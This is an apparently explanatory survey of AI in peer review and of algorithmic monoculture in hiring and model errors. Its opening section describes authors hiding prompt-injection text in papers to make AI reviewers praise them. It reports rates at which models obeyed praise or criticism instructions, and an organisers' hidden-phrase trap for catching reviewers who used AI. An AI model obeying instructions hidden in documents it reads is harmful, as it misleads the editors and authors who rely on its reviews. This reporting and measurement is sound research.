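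### Hidden instructions

Some authors have tried a cruder method, hiding text in their papers that tells AI reviewers to be favourable. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) describes 18 such papers, found on the preprint server arXiv in July 2025 after the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported on the practice. The text was white or in a tiny font so that people would not see it. Searches of four other preprint servers found no such papers.

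The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses other wordings, and authors could remove the text before posting a paper publicly. Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a trap would not need to ask for praise. Seven of the papers used the same sentence, which suggests that authors copied it from one another.

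Lin did not measure how well these texts worked on real reviews. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested simple instructions of this kind on ten models, using 1,000 papers from ICLR 2024. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of papers rated acceptable.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction to praise | Instruction to criticise |
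|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B) | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Human reviewers gave acceptable ratings 43 per cent of the time. Gemini and Mistral approved nearly everything even without a request for praise, so adding one could hardly help an author, but the last column shows how completely one sentence controlled their ratings. The models that did not follow the instructions also tended not to follow the required scoring format, often giving scores that were not on the scale. Keuper speculates that the ability to follow instructions precisely makes a model vulnerable.

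Whether hidden text works also depends on how the reviewer uses the model. Software that reads an image of the page misses white text, and in Lin's own trial, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. They also have no effect on a reviewer who works without AI. In Baumann and colleagues' analysis of ICLR 2026 decisions, about 57 per cent of papers had at least one review labelled as AI-generated, so many papers with hidden instructions would have had no AI-generated review to influence, and most of the others would also have had human reviewers.

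### The same weakness as a trap for reviewers

The organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, used hidden instructions against reviewers instead. One of their two policies banned reviewers from using language models at all, and the other let them use the models to understand papers and polish text. Reviewers could choose a policy or accept either, and nobody who insisted on using AI came under the ban.

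*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught people who broke the ban. The organisers hid text in each paper's PDF that told any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of a reviewer being assigned any given pair was less than one in ten billion, and a reviewer would almost never write both by accident. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every case.

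The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Many of these reviewers were also authors, and the conference required them to review in return for considering their own papers. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, that were linked to 398 of these reviewers.

The trap worked because different language models respond similarly to hidden text. In the organisers' tests shortly before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. Instructions hidden by authors could also work across many models, although a model may be less likely to follow a request for praise than a request for two harmless phrases.

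Most reviewers who broke the ban still went uncaught. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey after the conference, excluding the people already caught, in which 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The trap had flagged only 1.5 per cent of reviews under the ban. It could catch only reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in the answer without removing the phrases, and its existence was public for almost the whole review period. Like a fraud ring with a free exploit, the organisers could tolerate a low success rate because each attempt took almost no effort and a miss did them no harm.

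### The case for AI reviewers

The strongest evidence in favour of AI reviews comes from the AAAI-26 conference, where each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 each. It examined each paper in several stages, could run code and search the literature, and then criticised its own draft.

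In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.67 points for identifying technical errors. The AI reviews did worse on the other three criteria, dwelling more on minor issues, making more technical errors of their own and giving slightly more unhelpful suggestions. Authors' ratings of thoroughness also varied less for AI reviews than for human ones, so the system seems to have reduced the noise that comes from being assigned a careful or a careless reviewer.

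Participants chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from AI, so their opinions may have affected the ratings. In a separate test that did not depend on opinion, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published papers. The system found 64 per cent of them, against 43 per cent for a model given a single prompt. No human reviewers took this test, but Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at another conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

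The AAAI system gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer, so authors had little to gain from gaming it. It also had limited influence, with only 13.8 per cent of the responding committee members saying that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. About half agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught, and nearly as many that it had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find. These responses are a good reason to add an AI reviewer to a human panel, but they provide little evidence on whether AI should replace the panel.

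In a randomized experiment at ICML 2026, the organisers took papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random 10 per cent to reviewers under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of the moved papers and 26.5 per cent of the rest, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 per cent longer. For 940 papers with reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale.

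These results should reassure conferences that allow limited AI help. They are weaker evidence about the effect of AI use itself, because many reviewers ignored their policy. A detector classified 48 per cent of the reviews randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35 per cent of those assigned to the permissive policy. If the policy changed behaviour in only 13 per cent of reviews, the data would be consistent with AI use raising or lowering an affected review's score by up to half a point. The survey answers suggest that the policy changed behaviour in many more reviews, in which case the largest effect consistent with the data would be much smaller. The experiment also compared acceptance rates, which can stay the same even if different papers are accepted.

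### Effects on real decisions

No study has yet shown that rewriting a paper for AI reviewers, or hiding instructions in it, changes whether a real conference accepts it. The experiments measured scores from AI reviewers outside any live conference. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, notes that a changed score does not by itself show an effect on decisions, and may reflect clearer writing rather than manipulation. Before a conference decides, the paper also goes through other reviewers, the authors' replies, a discussion and an area chair, and any of these might correct an inflated score or be influenced by it.

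No one has repeated the NeurIPS experiment using AI to review for one or both committees, so nobody knows how many of the 203 split decisions AI reviewers would have prevented. NeurIPS 2026 set up a trial that randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with free use of it, or with a structured assistant, but its main outcome is how area chairs rate the reviews.

The duplicated-paper design could answer both questions. With the authors' consent, a conference could send an original paper to one committee and a rewritten version to another, with AI reviewers on some committees and only people on others. Two human committees already disagree on about 23 per cent of identical papers, so detecting a modest effect would take many papers. Detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 25 to 30 per cent between two groups of papers would take about 1,250 papers in each, more than NeurIPS duplicated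 in 2021.

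## How shared errors lower collective accuracy without an attacker

A group of decision-makers who share a model can do worse than a group who don't, even if nobody tries to manipulate them, because they tend to be wrong on the same cases (error correlation).

### The arithmetic of correlation

Suppose an insurer decides 1,000 claims and has a 2 per cent chance of getting each one wrong. It should expect 20 errors, whether one model decides the claims or many adjusters do. Correlation affects how far the actual number may stray from 20. Count each decision as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. With an error rate of p, each decision has a variance of p × (1 − p). Correlation increases the variance of the total just as it did for the adjusters' payments, so for N decisions with a correlation of r between any two,

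variance of the number of errors = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 14.7 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 44.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 140 |

At a correlation of 1, the insurer has a 98 per cent chance of making no errors and a 2 per cent chance of getting all 1,000 claims wrong. Its average accuracy is the same as before, but a company that can easily absorb 20 mistakes might not survive 1,000.

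When people combine several judgments into one, correlated errors make the result less accurate. If three reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time. If they always agree, the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

When N equally accurate judges have errors with a correlation of r, their average is as precise as the average of N / [1 + (N − 1) × r] independent judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that when ten AI forecasters used the same model, their errors had a correlation of 0.68, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. With different models, the correlation fell to 0.40 and the ten were equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more would hardly help, because at that correlation the equivalent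 number can't exceed 1 / 0.40 = 2.5. A simulated market of ten same-model agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than the 70.2 per cent that one agent achieved alone.

### Two firms and one shared ranking

When firms hire from the same pool, their errors interact even though they never vote or average their opinions, because each hire changes who is left for the others. Kleinberg and Raghavan study the simplest case, in which two firms each hire one person. The firms would agree on the best candidates if they could observe quality directly, but they have only imperfect rankings. Each can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy a more accurate one from a vendor that offers the same ranking to both. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available.

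Suppose there are three candidates, worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, in which a ranking's probability is divided by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If that factor is 2 for the private rankings and 2.15 for the shared one, a private ranking gets the whole order right 38 per cent of the time and the shared ranking 41 per cent. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

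| | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | $62,075 | $61,525 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | $63,605 | $61,652 |

A firm gains by using the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. So both use it, and each gets $61,652, $423 less than if both had kept their recruiters.

The two firms do worse with a shared ranking because the second firm doesn't judge the candidates independently. The best of the three candidates goes unhired whenever the shared ranking puts them last, which happens 12.9 per cent of the time. With two private rankings, the best candidate goes unhired only if the first firm passes them over and the second firm independently prefers the other remaining candidate. This happens 11.6 per cent of the time, even though each private ranking is less accurate than the shared one.

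The two firms' hires would be worth the most in total, $125,130, if one firm used the shared ranking and the other used its own recruiter. But the firm using its recruiter would get only $61,525 of that, so it would switch to the shared ranking.

Both firms choose the shared ranking and end up worse off only in a narrow range, when the ranking's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival used the shared ranking would do better with its own recruiter. Above it, the shared ranking would be accurate enough to leave both firms better off.

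### When the result holds

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists under two conditions. They call one of these a preference for the first position. It requires that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking is better, on average, than the second candidate on the same ranking. Equivalently, the firm that hires second prefers a fresh ranking to an equally accurate one that its rival has already used. Under this condition, a committee with two posts to fill would do better to meet again and rank the remaining candidates afresh than to hire the runner-up from its first meeting.

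The other condition is a preference for weaker competition, meaning that the firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking. This is because the rival is then less likely to have taken the best person.

The proof starts with a shared ranking exactly as accurate as the private ones. A firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does better with its own recruiter, because of the preference for the first position. If the shared ranking improves until the firm is indifferent between the two, two firms that share it do only as well as a firm with a recruiter does against a rival with the shared ranking. That firm would do better still if its rival also used a recruiter, because of the preference for weaker competition. If the shared ranking then improves slightly more, it becomes the better choice for each firm, but both are worse off than if they both used recruiters.

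Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates when each candidate's score is their true value plus noise from a bell curve or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. But they can fail. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 candidates and Laplace noise where the second firm preferred to share its rival's ranking. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing makes no difference, and each firm should use the most accurate ranking it can get.

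The calculated losses are small. In one example with three candidates, about 4 per cent of the total value is lost, and in another with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. A small loss in value can still be a large loss in profit. If both firms in the table had to fill their jobs, at $61,800 in wages per job, each would make $275 with private rankings and lose $148 with the shared one.

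### Many employers and many applicants

The advantage of independent judgments can be much larger when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with fewer jobs than applicants. All firms value the same qualities, but applicants differ in which firms they prefer. Each firm sees a score equal to the applicant's true value plus noise. The noise is the same for all firms in a monoculture and independent across firms in a polyculture.

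They assume that the market reaches a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to their matches. In their model, this works as if every firm set the same cutoff, made an offer to everyone who scored above it, and let applicants choose their favourite offer. An applicant in a monoculture gets a job if their one score clears the cutoff, while in a polyculture only their highest score has to clear it. Since that gives everyone more chances, the polyculture's cutoff has to be higher to fill the same number of jobs.

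When many firms evaluate applicants independently, hiring people on their highest score can select the best ones. Suppose the noise in each score is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, and Alice is worth 0.3 more than Bob. A single firm would rank Bob above Alice 24.5 per cent of the time. If 25 firms evaluate them independently, Bob's highest score still can't exceed his true value by more than 0.5, so it can beat Alice's highest only if the noise in all 25 of her scores is below 0.2. The chance of that is 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,500. With so many evaluations, nearly everyone gets at least one score close to their maximum possible, so the highest scores put people in roughly the right order. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the chance of getting a job approaches 1 for every applicant good enough to deserve one of the available places, and 0 for everyone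 else. Adding firms doesn't change a monoculture's accuracy.

This depends on extreme errors being rare enough. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that the opposite happens when the noise is long-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not much rarer than large ones. Suppose the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x², and Alice is worth 1 more than Bob. If Alice needs a lucky error of more than 10 to clear the cutoff, Bob needs one of more than 11, and his chance at any one firm is 83 per cent of hers. The cutoff rises with more firms, and once Alice needs an error of more than 100, Bob's chance is 98 per cent of hers. In the limit everyone has the same chance, and the market as a whole hires at random, even though each firm's scores contain some information.

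Exponential noise lies between these cases. The ratio between Bob's chance and Alice's at any one firm doesn't depend on the cutoff, so adding firms makes little difference. Peng and Garg compare a market with independent firms to a teacher who judges students by their best test result instead of averaging their results. Averaging would work for nearly any kind of noise.

Nobody knows in general which kind of noise real evaluations have. In the 2024 conference version of *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg tested the theory on trained models. They used census-type records of 13,593 people in Texas and treated those with incomes above a threshold as the good applicants. Each model used two of ten facts about a person to predict whether their income was above the threshold. Five simulated firms with 1,000 places each either used five different models or all used the same one. In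 47 of 50 sets of five models, the firms hired more accurately when each used a different model than when they all used any one of the five.

With Californian records, however, they did so in only 19 of 50, though they still beat the average of the five single-model markets in 44. Peng and Garg suggest that the Californian noise may not have had light enough tails. The test also favored polyculture, since models that look at different pairs of facts use more information in total. Firms that buy models trained on much the same data would gain less from using different ones.

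### Who gains from a shared score

Applicants can benefit from a monoculture even when firms don't. In Peng and Garg's model, anyone whose shared score clears the cutoff gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who is hired works at their favourite firm. In a polyculture, many people have to settle for whichever firm happened to score them highly. Hedden and Raghavan add that applicants with many offers may be able to bargain for higher wages.

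A monoculture leaves as many people without a job as a polyculture does, because the number of jobs is fixed, but it changes which people they are. A strong applicant whom the shared model underrates has no other chance, while in a polyculture with light-tailed noise some firm would almost certainly have noticed them. For some of these applicants, a monoculture raises the chance of getting their first choice but lowers the chance of getting any job.

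Polyculture also loses some accuracy when people submit different numbers of applications, because a weaker applicant who applies to 25 firms has more chances of a lucky score than a stronger one who applies to three. In American college admissions in 2021–22, students who sent 15 or more applications through a common online system were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Colleges would have to even out the number of applications per student to get the full benefit of independent judgments.

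### A limit on the loss when firms can choose

Peng and Garg compare a market where every firm must use the shared score with one where none does. Real firms can often choose, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds how much total value they can lose by choosing separately. The price of anarchy is the highest total value the firms could achieve, divided by their total in the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own. The paper generalises the two-firm model to any number of firms and any mixture of private and shared rankings, and proves that the price of anarchy is at most 2, so firms that choose freely get at least half of the best possible total in any equilibrium.

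The proof compares the people firms hire in equilibrium with those they would hire under the best arrangement. In equilibrium, some of the people in the best arrangement would already have gone to a firm that moved earlier. If these people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium achieves at least half too. Otherwise, people who would still be available when their firm's turn came account for more than half of the best total. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement and expect to hire someone at least as good. Since no firm can gain by switching in an equilibrium, the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total.

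The result requires that no candidate has a negative value and that every ranking is what Kleinberg and colleagues call stochastically consistent. This means that when all other candidates' positions are fixed, the ranking is at least as likely to put the remaining two in the right order as in the wrong one. Most standard models of random error meet this condition, but a ranking with a systematic bias against some group may not. If the right order can be less likely than the wrong one by up to a fraction δ, the limit becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.1 and 5 for δ = 0.5. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

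Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which firms lose nearly half the value they could have obtained. Two candidates are almost equally valuable, and a huge number of others are worthless. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first but orders everyone else at random. Another always puts both valuable candidates near the top. If every firm uses the first ranking, no firm gains by switching, and together they hire one valuable person when they could have hired two. Both rankings are shared, so the loss comes from settling on the worse monoculture.

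Losses may be far smaller in large markets. In the model of *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the price of anarchy approaches 1, meaning no loss, as the number of firms grows or each firm's capacity shrinks. This holds for both independent and correlated evaluations, provided the firms behave strategically.

Hedden and Raghavan use the limit of 2 to defend monoculture. They argue that if a shared model overlooks good candidates, a firm can profit by finding new information and hiring them, so a poor monoculture should not last. This is reasonable for competing employers who can afford their own evaluations. It is less reassuring where every vendor sells a similar model, because the price of anarchy measures the firms' losses only against the best they could do with the available rankings.

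### Pooling the judgments

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a monoculture can use everything independent firms know. They simulated a market with 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and whose evaluations had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the ordinary monoculture, all firms used the same evaluation of each candidate, while in the polyculture each firm had its own. In the third system, an ensemble, all firms used the average of the polyculture's evaluations.

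In every case, firms hired the best candidates with the ensemble, slightly worse ones with the polyculture, and worse ones still with the ordinary monoculture. The order was the same whether firms took turns hiring one person each or all filled ten jobs at once. With 25 firms, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the ensemble's noise to 0.5 / √25 = 0.1, and every hiring decision benefits from this, whereas each firm in the polyculture has only its own score.

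These figures assume independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan consider unlikely for algorithms as well as people. If the errors in the 25 evaluations had a correlation of 0.4, the average would have noise of about 0.33, and adding more firms could not bring it below 0.32. Correlation also weakens the polyculture, so both the average and the polyculture would have a smaller advantage over an ordinary shared model. It may be possible to reduce the correlation somewhat, since *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have equally accurate models that disagree about particular people.

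The simulation also leaves out the cost of the ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build one, because its designer would have to repeat the work of every firm. One firm might give candidates a personality test while another studies their social media, and adding both to a central system may cost more than it gains. To include human hiring managers' judgment, the designer would have to keep consulting them, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

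### Too little exploration

A shared model can also stop a group from learning. Suppose one kind of candidate succeeds in a job 60 per cent of the time and another kind 50 per cent, but nobody knows this. Of the first five hired of each kind, two of the better kind and three of the worse kind succeed. An employer who always picks the kind with the higher success rate so far will now hire the worse kind. As long as the worse kind's record stays above 40 per cent, which is likely when its true rate is 50, the employer will never try the better kind again or discover the mistake.

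Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They analyse it as a bandit problem, in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards and each choice reveals only the chosen option's result. Everyone starts with the same few results and then picks whichever option has done better so far. In the monoculture, each person sees all earlier results, while in the polyculture, people are split into groups and see only their own group's results. The system fails if someone who looked at all the results at the end would not identify the better option.

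Hedden and Raghavan prove that the monoculture is more likely to fail than separate groups if the process runs for long enough. Suppose that, after the shared early results, a group has a 20 per cent chance of settling permanently on the worse option. The monoculture is a single group, so it fails 20 per cent of the time. Five separate groups fail only if all five settle on the worse option, which has a chance of 0.2^5, or about 0.03 per cent. If at least one group settles on each option, the combined records will contain plenty of results for both.

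This measures whether the information exists, but someone still has to collect it. A group that has settled on the worse option will keep choosing it until it sees the other groups' results. An insurer could face the same problem if it investigated only the claims its model marked as suspicious. It would learn nothing about fraud among the rest, while adjusters with different suspicions would at least investigate a wider range of claims.

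A monoculture can also be designed to explore. Some algorithms favour options with uncertain value, since these might turn out better than they look. Hedden and Raghavan cite research by Li, Raymond and Bergman on hiring at a large American company. There, such an algorithm chose a more demographically diverse set of candidates than algorithms that picked those with the highest estimated quality. Hedden and Raghavan worry that users might reject a system that gives them worse options today to help others later, but note that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn all experiment this way. Some exploration also happens by accident, when users have different tastes or ignore the recommendations.

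Firms also have to explore when they hire, because they can't all employ the same person. Hedden and Raghavan tested whether this removes the problem by simulating firms that hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, with everyone learning how each hire turned out. The polyculture still made better hires than an ordinary monoculture, and an observer with all the information could better identify the best candidates at the end. A monoculture that pooled all the firms' initial information made much better hires than either, and left the observer about as well informed as the polyculture did. Real firms rarely publish their employees' performance, so they would probably learn more slowly than the simulated ones under any of these systems.

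## How alike deployed models are, and how that is measured

A group loses more by sharing a model if its members would otherwise have failed on different cases more often. Researchers have measured this in real hiring decisions and in hundreds of language models. They found considerable similarity, but they disagree about how much of it comes from shared flaws, because decision-makers with nothing in common can still fail on the same hard case.

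### Outcome homogenization

One measure starts with the people who receive the decisions. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), introduced the idea of outcome homogenization and a ratio to measure it:

outcome homogenization = share of people whom every institution rejects / product of the institutions' rejection rates

Suppose the same people apply to two insurers, and each insurer turns down 20 per cent of them. If the insurers decided independently, both would turn down 4 per cent of applicants (0.2 × 0.2). Dividing the actual rate of joint rejection by this expected rate gives a ratio, which is 1 when joint rejections are as common as independent decisions would produce. If both insurers turn down 10 per cent of applicants, the ratio is 2.5. If they use the same model, they turn down the same 20 per cent, and the ratio is 5.

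Dividing by the expected rate keeps institutions from looking homogeneous merely because they reject a lot of people. But the highest possible ratio grows quickly with the number of institutions. If ten insurers each rejected half their applicants, a shared model would give a ratio of 512, so it helps to also report the share of people rejected everywhere. A high ratio also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. For example, someone who applies for jobs as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam should expect to be rejected everywhere.

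The same paper tested whether models built from the same materials tend to fail the same people. The researchers trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance, using either the same people's census records for every task or different people's for each. Sharing records reliably increased homogenization, especially when there were few records. Building several models on one large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it.

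### Four million job applications

The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5, about 58 per cent on average. Positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications, so employers probably rejected most of the applicants the model didn't recommend without a person considering them.

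Most employers had their own models, but all the models came from one vendor and relied on much the same games. Only 42 models served more than one company, and very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. Even so, 10 per cent of the people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them, and neither were 4 per cent of those who applied to ten.

If every position had rejected the average 42 per cent of applicants and the decisions had been independent, about 3 per cent of people would have received no recommendation after four applications and 0.02 per cent after ten. This comparison is rough because some positions were much stricter than others. But Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rejection rates in their baseline, and for every number of applications, more people were rejected from every position they applied to than the baseline predicted.

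Part of the reason is that pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. If someone played badly because they were tired, every employer they applied to through pymetrics in that period assessed them on the same results. With separate interviews, a bad day would have been occasion noise that affected one application. Here it became an error that all the employers shared, and giving each employer a completely different model would not have removed it.

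For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants who heard back from no company was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Some of the companies may have used screening software, but probably not all from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the extra rejections in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of centralised screening.

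The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in merit that would lead separate employers to reject the same person. Real applicants differ in merit, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of it, so some of the people whom every model rejected may have been poor candidates. The experiment also covered only entry-level jobs and rarely sent the same résumé twice, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés with the same name and main characteristics as one person to follow an applicant across companies.

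They also checked whether people could have avoided rejection by applying elsewhere. Since the models always give the same output for the same game results, pymetrics could run the results of 939 randomly sampled applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations.

Nobody applies for 495 jobs, and many of them would be in the wrong country or profession. Bommasani and colleagues therefore narrowed the choice to models that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had actually faced, which left an average of 145 models per person. When they drew at random from these, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Success meant only that a human recruiter would read the application.

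The records also show how averages across a vendor's clients can conceal discrimination. Under a standard that American regulators use, a hiring process may deserve investigation if it selects one racial group less than 80 per cent as often as the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 90 per cent. But 10.6 per cent of the individual positions with enough data fell short of the standard for Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

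All this evidence concerns one vendor, whose models judged people by how they played short games. Language models that read résumés have far more information, and might be more or less alike than that vendor's models.

### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 language models, mostly using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face. Two good models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers measured how often a pair chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

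| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Actual agreement | 60% | 42% |
| Extra agreement if one company made both | 2 points | 7 points |
| Extra agreement if both are more accurate | 14 points | 5 points |

The last two rows come from a statistical analysis that estimates each factor's effect separately. "More accurate" means one standard deviation above the average model. On HELM, the accuracy of two models predicted how alike their errors were much better than whether they came from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, company was the slightly better predictor, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points.

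An organisation that buys the two best models from different companies may therefore get less variety than it expects. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in this study, so they will make fewer errors on questions like these. If more accurate models still tend to make more similar errors, the errors that remain may be even more alike.

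Shared errors are also hard to notice when one model checks another's work, because a judge that would have chosen the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, often by more when the judge and the model it graded came from the same company.

In a separate test, 20 language models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues then simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With 20 different models, the share fell to about 20 per cent, but independent decisions would have left out only 0.3 per cent, so the homogenization ratio was still above 60. Some of these applicants were probably bad matches for the job, which would raise the ratio however the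 firms made their decisions.

When each firm had one job to fill, using the newest model from each of five companies produced better hires than using randomly chosen models. The newest models were more alike, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A single shared model produced the worst hires of any arrangement that used language models, as the theory of hiring markets predicts.

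In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested two opposite concerns, monoculture and the possibility that equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which one an institution chooses. They examined 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. The results fell between the extremes. The models were similar, but they rarely left anyone with no chance of a favourable decision, and changing the prompt produced some variety even in a single model's decisions.

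This is more reassuring than the résumé simulation, but the two are compatible, because how many people are rejected everywhere depends on how selective each institution is as well as on how alike the models are. An applicant is much more likely to be rejected everywhere if each institution accepts only the top quarter than if each requires only a passing score.

### Hard cases or shared flaws

These comparisons need a baseline, the rate at which decision-makers would agree if they shared no flaws. The simplest baselines use only each model's overall error rate or treat all wrong answers as equally likely, and both can be misleading.

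Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of questions right. Half the questions are easy, and both models get them all right. The other half are hard, and each model independently gets 40 per cent of them wrong. Both models are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the hard questions, or 8 per cent of all questions. A baseline calculated only from their accuracy would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. The models fail together twice as often as this baseline only because the same questions are hard for both.

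Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this matters in practice. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams. In its simplest form, it says that

chance of a right answer = Φ(a × θ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how much ability matters on that question, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The researchers fitted this formula to the data, subtracted the predicted chance from what each model actually did, and checked whether the leftovers still moved together from one model to another.

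When the formula treated every question as equally easy, the differences between its predictions and the models' actual answers were strongly correlated across models, much as earlier studies had found. When it allowed questions to differ in difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Jo and colleagues applied the formula to each possible answer separately, so it could also account for tempting wrong answers. Kim and colleagues had listed both difficulty and tempting answers as limitations of their measure. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

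*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its language models had apparently missed. All 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. Flaws in the test explained some of this agreement. Where the answer key was wrong, the models may have agreed on the right answer.

Jo and colleagues may have missed flaws that the models share, because they had to estimate how hard each question was from the models' own answers. If the same trick fools every language model, their formula rates the question as hard, even if a child would see through it. In an insurer's data, a forged invoice that fooled every model would likewise look like a difficult claim.

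They demonstrated the problem by changing which models they included. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the excess correlation vanished because there were no other models to contrast them with. It returned as they added models from other developers. The same thing happened with 40 models of one type, random forests, that they had trained to predict people's incomes. Similarity is therefore hardest to detect this way when all the models being compared are very alike.

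Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement between models. The baseline could include a hidden property of each question that determines exactly which models will get it right. Once that property is known, one model's answer gives no further information about another's, so the models count as independent. Such a baseline would fit the data perfectly but be useless for measuring how alike the models are. Jo and colleagues recommend including a varied set of models, deciding beforehand which kinds of agreement the baseline should account for, and checking whether the conclusion holds under a different reasonable baseline.

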